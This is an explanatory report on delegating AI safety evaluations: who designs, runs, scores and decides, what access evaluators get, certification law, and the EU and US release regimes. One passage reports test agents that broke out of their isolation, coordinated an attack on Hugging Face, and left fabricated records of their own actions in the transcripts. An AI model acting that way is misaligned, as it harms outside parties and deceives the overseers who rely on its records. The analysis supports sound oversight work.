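# Who May Run AI Safety Evaluations: Delegating Tests to Developers, Contractors and Third Parties

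## The steps of a safety evaluation and the parties who can carry them out

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards, done to judge the system's risks. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI evaluate new models before deciding whether to release them and with what protections. They also hire firms to recruit test subjects and grade answers, and let outside research groups try the models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models too. Much of this outside work is delegation, in which the company gives another party a task but keeps responsibility for the decision that the task informs.

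Few laws specify who must carry out each step of a safety evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found that only the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere in that sample, company policy and private agreements mostly determine who does each step.

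### One evaluation from start to finish

The steps of a full evaluation are naming a risk, designing a test for it, getting access to the model, drawing out what the model can do, running the test, scoring it, interpreting the scores, reporting them and deciding what to do in response. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 that went through nearly all of these steps. The trial tested whether chatbots help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the team belonged to Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

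The risk is that a chatbot might give a beginner skills that normally take long training beside an expert. Developers' release rules address versions of this risk. In its June 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic sets one threshold at the point where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

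Before anyone can test a sentence like that, someone has to decide who counts as a beginner, which tasks can safely stand in for the weapon, and how much help is significant. Active Site chose five laboratory tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), each had a seat on that panel, though by the team's account they had no authority over the design. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with a quite different design, conducted entirely on screen. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered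 written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Both studies measure "novice uplift", the extra ability that a model gives a beginner, but the same model might look worrying in one and harmless in the other.

Active Site's participants used the current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, switched off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such filters can hide the full extent of a model's abilities. But using an unfiltered model well still takes skill. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, and here it consisted of a four-hour course in using chatbots.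 Of the participants with chatbots, 40% never uploaded an image, and those with and without chatbots both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient users might have got more out of the same models, and warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The run took eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 participants, 77 to chatbots plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, for 39 four-hour sessions. Two couriers who knew the assignments carried samples to staff who did not, and instruments then counted the cells and measured the DNA. The scoring still needed a human decision. After the study ended but before the analysts learned who belonged to which group, the team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value because of limits in the experimental set-up.

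Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence against uplift, because with so few completions the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance across all participants, but it was slightly larger and met the threshold among those who attended at least 35 sessions. A later analysis, which pooled the tasks, estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially raise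 completion of the whole procedure. A regulator who fears rare catastrophes could reasonably focus on the top of that interval, while a company with a launch date could reasonably focus on the headline figure.

Before the paper appeared, the advisory panel considered whether publishing it could do harm, and authorised publication. Active Site's part ended there, since the developers, not Active Site, had the power to decide what should happen to the models.

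According to its June 2026 system card, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 in-house and brought in outside specialists to attack the model and grade some of the results. The evidence was mixed. In one exercise, biologists paired with AI specialists designed a defence against an engineered crop disease, and two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert beat all three teams that had one. In another, five teams drew up catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It could not be fully confident whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, for known weapons, so it treated the model as having crossed it and applied the matching protections. The company's subject experts write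 up their findings, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of what they mean for the company's risk assessment.

### Three stages

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares oversight in nine high-risk settings such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, divides any audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging the evidence in a report. Its example is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Someone selects or writes the questions, someone runs the model on them, and someone interprets the scores and decides whether more tests or corrections are needed.

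Most of the steps fit this scheme easily. Naming the risk and designing the test are part of developing methods. Gaining access, eliciting and running are part of collecting evidence, and interpreting and reporting are part of judging it. Scoring is harder to place because it collects evidence when a machine counts living cells but requires judgment when an expert grades an attack plan for plausibility. The stages also do not always come in order, as the late change to Active Site's pass mark shows.

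A developer's judgement of risk can also change without any new test score. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

The scheme only partly covers the last step, deciding, because Stein and colleagues leave enforcement aside. In practice, the threshold judgement often determines the decision. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Opus 5 as no greater than that of Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But a party that judges the evidence may have no say in what follows. Almost every public evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on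 its findings.

### The parties

Five kinds of party can do some or all of this work. The developer trains the model. It knows the most about how the model was made, has access to everything from the training data to the staff, and wants to release the model. The operator runs or deploys a system, often one built on another company's model. It knows its own users and settings and wants a product that works, but it may have access to the model only through a paid interface.

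A contractor runs tests according to a client's instructions. It has expertise in its field and an incentive to win more work from the client, and it can access only what the client provides. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists an Anthropic trial in which SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants. The participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

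A third-party evaluator is separate from the developer, sets at least part of its own method and reaches its own conclusions. One example is METR, a research organisation that has tested models from several developers. Third-party evaluators know methods that the developer's staff may not have thought of, and they depend on people believing their findings, but they usually have access only to what the developer allows. An embedded evaluator is a third party that works inside the developer, with access to internal models, records and staff.

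A public body is a government agency, regulator or state institute. It answers to the public, and it may have security clearances and a legal mandate that give it access private groups lack. But Stein and colleagues rate its resources as inflexible and expect it to build expertise mainly where the public already cares about the risk. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks. Another Anthropic system card lists biological red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

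Writers often number these parties, but not always in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls developers first parties, their contractors second parties and outside evaluators third parties. In the older field of checking products against requirements, the second party is the buyer, as Quality Magazine explains. There, a hospital that tests a chatbot before buying it would be a second party, but the developer's contractor would not.

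Bommasani and colleagues credit third parties with scale, diversity and independence, because thousands of people with varied backgrounds are willing to look for faults. This reasoning applies when testing is open to many researchers. A single small team under a confidentiality agreement offers less scale and diversity, and its independence depends on terms that outsiders may never see.

### Levels of access

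An evaluator's findings depend heavily on how much access it has to the model. With black-box access, it can send the model inputs and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Active Site's participants had this kind of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or some of the internal signals (activations) it produces as it works. With white-box access, which is full access, the evaluator can study all the activations, calculate how small internal changes would alter the output, and train the model further. Safeguards are a separate matter, since an evaluator with black-box access may be testing a version that does not refuse requests.

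Charnock and colleagues describe the benefits and risks of each level of access. Black-box access protects the developer's secrets best, but an evaluator who can only sample outputs cannot be highly confident that a dangerous ability is absent. Deeper access lowers the chance of missing one, but it also gives the evaluator more to leak or misuse. Someone who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and someone who can retrain a model and inspect its filters learns how to get round them.

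Charnock and colleagues also count information and time as forms of access. An evaluator who does not know which safeguards were active, or what the developer's own tests found, can easily misread a score. Evaluators' time with a model before release ranges from none to more than twenty working days. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest defining it with three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, would suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

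### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and licensing

Active Site's trial was an evaluation. It produced evidence about what some models could help people do, but did not pass or fail any model. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, as when accountants examine a listed company's annual report. An audit of an AI developer might check whether the company followed its own risk procedures, and it may include evaluations. Stein and colleagues also count exploratory evaluations as audits.

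Certification is a formal decision that a system or company meets stated requirements. *What is certification?* (International Accreditation Forum (IAF), 2021) gives the example of the ISO 9001 certificate for a company's quality management. Accreditation is a formal finding that the assessor, a laboratory or certifier, is competent to do a defined kind of work. The US government's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, for instance, accredits testing and calibration laboratories. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, makes the same distinction between certification and accreditation in *Accreditation and certification, what is the difference ?*. Licensing is legal permission to do the work at all, which the state can withdraw. American state boards, for example, license public accountants and can revoke the licence.

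An accredited laboratory therefore need not certify anything. NVLAP, the American programme, describes its accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence", not a guarantee of the laboratory's data. If an accreditor had approved Active Site's laboratory for counting cells, readers would have had more reason to trust the counts, but the approval would not have been evidence that any chatbot was safe.

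A test report is not a certificate. The programme's handbook, published by NIST (2016), the US standards agency that runs it, requires any report carrying the programme's name to state that the client may not use it to claim product certification or government endorsement. The laboratory may call itself "accredited" but not "certified". It may report a pass or a fail if the customer asks for one, but PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of training slides, notes that it must then apply a defined rule that allows for measurement uncertainty. The international standards bodies' draft guide, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), also separates testing from certification, with "selection and determination" under one heading and "review, decision and attestation" under another.

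AI evaluation has few settled rules about who may carry out each step, so a reader of a system card has to work out who did what and how far to trust each party. Active Site's result was easier to believe because an outside statistician assigned the participants. It is less clear that a hired firm should choose the pass mark, or that a developer should have the final say on what its own model's scores mean. The main question is which steps can be delegated without making the final decision less trustworthy.

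## What is handed over and what is kept when testing is delegated

A party that delegates a test stays answerable for the decision that follows. Anthropic delegated the grading of weapon plans to Deloitte but still had to decide what the grades meant for its model. If a law let Deloitte declare the model fit for release and required everyone else to accept that decision, this would be a transfer of authority rather than delegation. When a university group tests a public model on its own initiative, neither has happened, because nobody gave it the task.

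A party that delegates testing keeps responsibility in practice only if it can ask how the tester reached the result, have the work repeated, and decide against the tester's recommendation.

When testing is delegated, different parties can control four things. Design is the choice of what to test, which tasks to use, and what counts as a pass. Resources are the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Execution is running the test, and the final decision settles what happens to the model. Suppose a developer asks a virologist to write the questions, pays a contractor to put them to the model on the developer's own servers, and keeps the launch decision. The virologist then controls part of the design, and the contractor controls only execution. Because the developer controls the resources, it can end the test at any time by closing the contractor's account.

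### Design without resources, and the reverse

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one party controls the design of an evaluation and another controls the resources. It divides "design authority" into two levels. An institution with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm, which measures and automatic scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. An institution with content authority supplies tasks, data or translations within rules that someone else wrote. "Infrastructure authority" is control over the resources and the terms on which others may use them. An evaluator has it if no provider can withdraw the resources at will during the funded period, so a research grant counts in full, but a technology company's free computing credits count only in part.

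Crossing the two kinds of authority gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Lelapa AI, a South African company that built and tested its own language model |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages that ran on computing credits |
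| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a joint test of AI agents |
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in the same test |

Adan and colleagues first applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed a test but did not control its resources never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. One of these teams, the research community Masakhane, wrote a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could see only inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access. Hardware is not always the obstacle. A Spanish-led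 study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet the hospitals in five African countries that supplied scans had no documented part in the design or the analysis.

To find out whether the pattern merely reflected a shortage of money, the team looked at a richer group, the international network of AI safety institutes. The network published three joint testing exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. It had ten member institutes, and the United States did not take part in the last exercise, which leaves 29 records, one per institute per exercise. In eight, the institute led all or part of the exercise and also ran the models. In five, it ran models without leading. In nine, it translated, marked answers, wrote tasks or analysed results, with no record of it running models. The other seven are blank because the report on the first exercise names only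 its three leads.

Different institutes can design and run the same tests, as Kenya's and Singapore's did in the July 2025 exercise. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools that the AI agents would use in them. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. The reports record no model run by Kenya in any exercise, but they record none by Canada either, so national income alone does not explain this division of work. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 but had no recorded role in designing them.

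These records come from published reports, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. "None recorded" does not prove that Kenya never ran a model, or show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to. The coding also has a weakness: for the joint exercises, Adan and colleagues infer who controlled the resources from who ran the models, which is not the same thing. This mattered little for models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which anyone with enough computing power can download. With an unreleased model on a developer's servers, an institute could run every test itself and still lose access the next day.

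The framework does not cover the final decision, and no release depended on these exercises, but it does indicate what a decision-maker needs to keep. A decision-maker that hands over the whole design can check whether a test was run properly, but not whether it was the right test. If it hands over all control of the resources, it cannot even check whether the test was run properly.

### The case for keeping certification central

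In one widely discussed arrangement, many parties test a model and a public body makes the final decision. Belfield (2024) calls his version "release gate regulation" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies and independent bodies, including government institutes, would test a new model, and a regulator would then decide whether to authorise its deployment. If the evidence were insufficient, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

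The reasoning behind such a gate has four premises. Releasing a powerful model puts people at risk who have no part in the decision. Whoever decides on their behalf should answer to them and gain nothing from the release. Someone can judge evidence without having produced it. The public body is competent to judge it. If all four are true, whoever runs the tests best can run them, but the public body should issue the certificate.

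**Risk to outsiders.** An incident in July 2026 makes this premise hard to deny. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay against government licensing of AI, reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test. Because the attack happened during an evaluation, a check before release would have come too late. The premise therefore supports public control of dangerous testing as much as public control of release.

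Depp instead objects that many risks arise only in use. The same model poses less risk as a coding assistant in a disposable test environment than as an agent with the passwords to critical infrastructure, and the operator, not the developer, chooses how to use it. This is a good reason to doubt that one certificate could cover every use of a model. The objection is weaker for harms that don't require a careless operator, such as expert help with making a pathogen. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot take back the copies, so release may be the last point at which anyone can decide whether to accept such risks.

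**An accountable decider with no stake.** In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a system in which public safety depends on which chief executive is in charge. Her example is Anthropic's decision, welcomed by many, to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. A different executive could have chosen otherwise, and the public would have had no say either way.

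Depp replies that officials have interests too. He cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A large developer can spread the cost of a mandatory audit over billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up cannot, so a safety rule can protect the incumbents. To avoid this, Belfield would regulate only the largest training runs, for which compliance would be a small part of the total cost. Depp considers computing power a poor proxy for harm. Belfield accepts that it is only a proxy, but points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

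Neither of them deals with the government's own stake. Hatheway notes that the stated policy of the US administration is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and an official who serves that policy has an interest in whether an American model is released. No decision-maker meets the "no stake" condition perfectly. A public body can come closer than a company, but mainly because the law can make it publish its criteria, give reasons and defend them in court, and the premise is much weaker without those duties.

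**Judging evidence that others produced.** The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this can be. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had produced none of the evidence they examined. Depp recounts that they reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts but had no direct access to the main internal model or to some of the infrastructure. Parts of the record were missing, and the rest was so large that they had to analyse it with other AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable. They found that portions of about 7% of the transcripts contained fabricated records of actions the tested agents had supposedly taken. After six days on site and with roughly $400,000 in donated computing credits, they had only preliminary answers.

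Depp concludes from this that no assessment can certify a changing system as safe. But the investigation also supports the premise, because outsiders discovered how the agents had organised themselves and that some records were false. Their main handicap was limited access, which a law could widen. Someone who read only a summary of the test would have been unlikely to spot the forgeries.

This is also the best answer to the fear that the decider will become a rubber stamp. An official who wrote the pass criteria, can open the raw records, and has staff to repeat a sample of the tests has much stronger grounds for refusing to sign than one who receives only a finished report and a recommendation. Belfield's regulator could also send a developer back for more evidence, so it would have an option besides approving or forbidding. These safeguards take time and money, and a public body under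 pressure not to delay a launch may let them lapse.

**Competence** is the weakest premise at present. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain its enforcement powers. Hatheway says that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Judging a test takes fewer people than running one, and some public bodies can do both. The British institute, for example, led part of all three joint exercises. But a public body that hands over all its testing will probably find it harder to recruit and keep people who can tell a good test from a bad one, so it has to do some of the testing itself if it wants to keep the decision.

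Even a competent and independent decider might do harm if its certificate created false confidence. Depp argues that no finite set of tests can show that a model will never behave unacceptably with unknown prompts, tools and updates. A company could still advertise the certificate as proof of safety, and might use it as a defence in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from challenging its approved design and labelling under state law.

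A legislature can limit both problems. It can require a certificate to name one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, and to lapse when either changes. It can also provide that a certificate is no defence in court, and Depp himself urges Congress not to make passing a federal evaluation an automatic defence. But someone always has to decide whether to release a model, and his point about finite tests applies whoever that is, because the evidence is equally incomplete. A developer's own system card can also leave readers too confident. The objection does rule out certifying a model simply as "safe".

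Depp prefers continuous checks throughout a system's life to a single examination. This is compatible with a public power to withdraw a model after release. The four premises reasonably support giving a public body the final decision on the most severe risks, if it has access to the raw records, repeats some tests and must give reasons. They offer weaker support for requiring its approval before every release.

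### Two legal limits on delegation

A public body that makes the final decision may still want to hire help, but American and European law both restrict how much it can delegate. The United States restricts the delegation of inherently governmental functions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. They include work that requires discretion in applying the government's authority. The Act expressly excludes gathering information and giving officials advice.

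The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, spelled out the rule in a 2011 policy letter. The letter lists approving federal licences among the functions that only officials may perform. It also bars contractors from work so close to the agency's final product that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision.

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to license AI models. A contractor could recruit participants, write attack prompts, run the model, grade its answers and recommend a decision, but it could not grant the licence. It could decide how much risk is acceptable only if official policy had already narrowed the choice and officials reviewed the result. If officials routinely signed the contractor's draft findings without examining them, the contractor would in effect still be making the decisions.

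The rule is narrower than its name suggests. It limits what federal agencies may contract out, so it does not affect the firms that a developer hires. It also does not stop Congress from giving a task to private people by statute, as it did in aviation, where the regulator may authorise them to issue certificates.

The European limit comes from the Court of Justice's 1958 decision in *Meroni v High Authority* (Case 9/56). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two bodies set up under Belgian private law to run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment under the scheme. The High Authority said it had adopted the two bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the Court annulled the demand.

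Under the resulting doctrine, an EU institution may delegate only powers it has, and the delegate must observe the same duties as the institution, such as giving reasons. The institution may hand over "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it can check against objective criteria. It may not hand over discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility". In 2014 the Court was less strict with an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, and upheld its power to ban certain financial trades in an emergency. The legislation had set precise conditions, and courts could review each ban. A private contractor would find it harder to rely on that case, because the Court stressed that the agency was a public body created by the EU legislature.

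Under *Meroni*, a contractor could run a written AI evaluation protocol for the Commission, report the scores, and probably state whether the model had passed a threshold the Commission had fixed. The Commission itself would have to decide whether a new kind of risk is tolerable or whether a model must leave the market. It can give work to the AI Office without this problem, because the office is part of the Commission. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, but their findings do not replace its decision.

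In most cases the two rules would lead to the same division of work, but the American rule depends on whether a federal employee made the decision, while *Meroni* depends on how much discretion came with the delegated power. *Meroni* is therefore harder to satisfy in AI safety, where agreed criteria are scarce and a contractor who applies "objective" ones may have had to invent them.

### Who now decides on release

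In both the European Union and the United States, the developer decides whether to release a new model, but the two governments can interfere with that decision in different ways.

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many purposes, but developers of the riskiest of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission formally asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

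The Commission's known steps up to December 2026 were milder than that. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

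A further part of the Act began to apply on 2 December. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains. The ban applies to one kind of product and does not give the Commission a say in the release of general-purpose models.

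The United States has no comparable statute. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway objects that a review with no consequences, as under such arrangements, is not meaningful oversight. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted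 partners receive it.

The agencies have what Adan and colleagues call design authority over these tests. The developers control access to the models and keep the release decision. The order disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully.

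Within weeks the government intervened in another way. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" in June on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The ban was imposed through export controls, which the Center for American Progress says ended all public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Later that month the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be restricted, at the government's request, to a small set of American companies.

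Both think tanks, which are usually on different sides of American politics, concluded that the voluntary scheme had in effect become licensing. The evidence is one clear case of compulsion and one apparent request. Still, a developer that has seen the government force a rival's model off the market may not feel free to refuse official requests.

It is hard to say more because the government has kept the rules secret. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, The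 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. A public body that decides by unpublished criteria has the power that the case for central certification would give it, without the accountability that was supposed to justify it.

The latest federal step leaves more of the work to the companies. On 3 December officials met six firms that had signed a White House accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the firms agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding.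 The announced deadlines give neither the auditor nor the government a veto over release.

Congress may change this in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That would give the US government an explicit power in law, closer to the one the EU already has.

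## Routine tests and assessments that depend on judgement

Under both the American rule on inherently governmental functions and the European *Meroni* doctrine, a public body may delegate work that follows fixed criteria, but officials must keep discretion. Anyone who applies these rules to AI evaluation must be able to distinguish work that follows fixed criteria from work that requires discretion.

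A test is routine if competent testers who follow its written procedure get the same result. An assessment requires judgement if its result depends on choices that no written procedure settles. Appearance is a poor guide to which kind a test is, so it is safer to give several teams the same model and instructions and compare their results. For example, counting how often a model refuses a fixed list of requests looks routine, and estimating whether it could run a fraud by itself looks like a matter of judgement, but either impression could be wrong.

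### Reproducibility between testers

Laboratories that test steel or drinking water have long made such comparisons, and the standard method is ISO 5725. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes the basic method, which relies on two properties defined in *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020). Repeatability is the agreement between results when one operator in one laboratory applies the same method to identical objects, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, apply the same method to identical objects. In AI evaluation, a "laboratory" can be any team that tests a model.

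The method treats each result as the sum of the overall average, the laboratory's own deviation from that average, and random error from run to run. If the deviation and the error are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r² is the variance within one laboratory, s_L² is the variance between laboratories, and s_R² is the total, which ISO calls the reproducibility variance. Terminology varies between fields. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) notes that Gauge R&R, another common method, uses "reproducibility" for the between-laboratory variance alone.

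Two invented tests show how the formula can be used. Suppose a law sets a pass mark, and a model's true average on each test is 10 points short of it. In the refusal test, laboratories send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. The spread is 1 point between laboratories and 1 point within each, so s_R is √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 points. The pass mark is then seven standard deviations away, and any competent laboratory will fail the model. In the agent test, each laboratory builds its own tools around the model and sets it long tasks. The spread is 12 points between laboratories and 4 within each, so s_R is √(144 + 16), or about 12.6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, as ISO's method roughly assumes, about one laboratory in five would pass the same model, and a developer that could choose its own tester might look for one of those.

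Repeating the agent test in the same laboratory barely helps. Sixteen runs reduce the random error but not the laboratory's own deviation, so the spread falls only to about 12.0 and the chance of a wrong pass stays near 20%. Running the test once in each of four laboratories would reduce that chance to about 6%. Error bars that a team calculates from its own repeat runs include s_r but not s_L, which is much larger in this example.

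The model's distance from the pass mark matters as much as the spread in laboratories' results. If the model were 60 points below the mark, practically every laboratory would fail it on the agent test, so that test would be routine enough for the purpose. If it were 1 point below, about a quarter of laboratories would pass it even on the refusal test.

The formula has limits when applied to AI. ISO intends the basic method for standardised procedures that several laboratories already use regularly, and few AI evaluations meet that condition. Testers also have to specify what they are holding constant. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), which applies definitions from the science of measurement to language processing and machine learning, quotes the rule that repeatability exists only relative to a stated set of conditions. For an AI model, these would include its version,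 the prompt, the tools, the output length limit and the grading method.

Teams can still learn something from the ISO statistics when their methods differ. In *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018), laboratories tested porous materials by different techniques and used these statistics, believing they would show how consistent the data were. AI testers who compare results have usually used different methods too.

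### What happened when three institutes tested one model

The joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are the closest thing AI has to an interlaboratory study. In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results.

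One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The British and American margins of error were 0.6 and 0.5 points, far too small to explain the gap. After sharing code and reading one another's logs, the teams traced the gap to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and to their limits on output length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The standard deviation across the three scores fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9, although three institutes are too few for a reliable estimate.

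The institutes deliberately put different amounts of work into their prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, so the differences in their results were not errors. With basic instructions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's test and 77.5 in Singapore's, which also gave it four examples. The American team spent longer refining its prompts, gave more precise instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed only when the American institute ran the test.

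The GSM8K difference came from omissions in the written procedure, which the institutes could fix once they had found them. On SQuAD2.0, they could have agreed on one prompt only after deciding whether to measure what the model does for an ordinary user or what it can do at its best. The 9-point range shows how much a defensible choice of prompt can change a score, even on a benchmark that the network considered too easy for current models. It does not show how much the institutes' scores would have differed by accident, because they varied their prompts on purpose.

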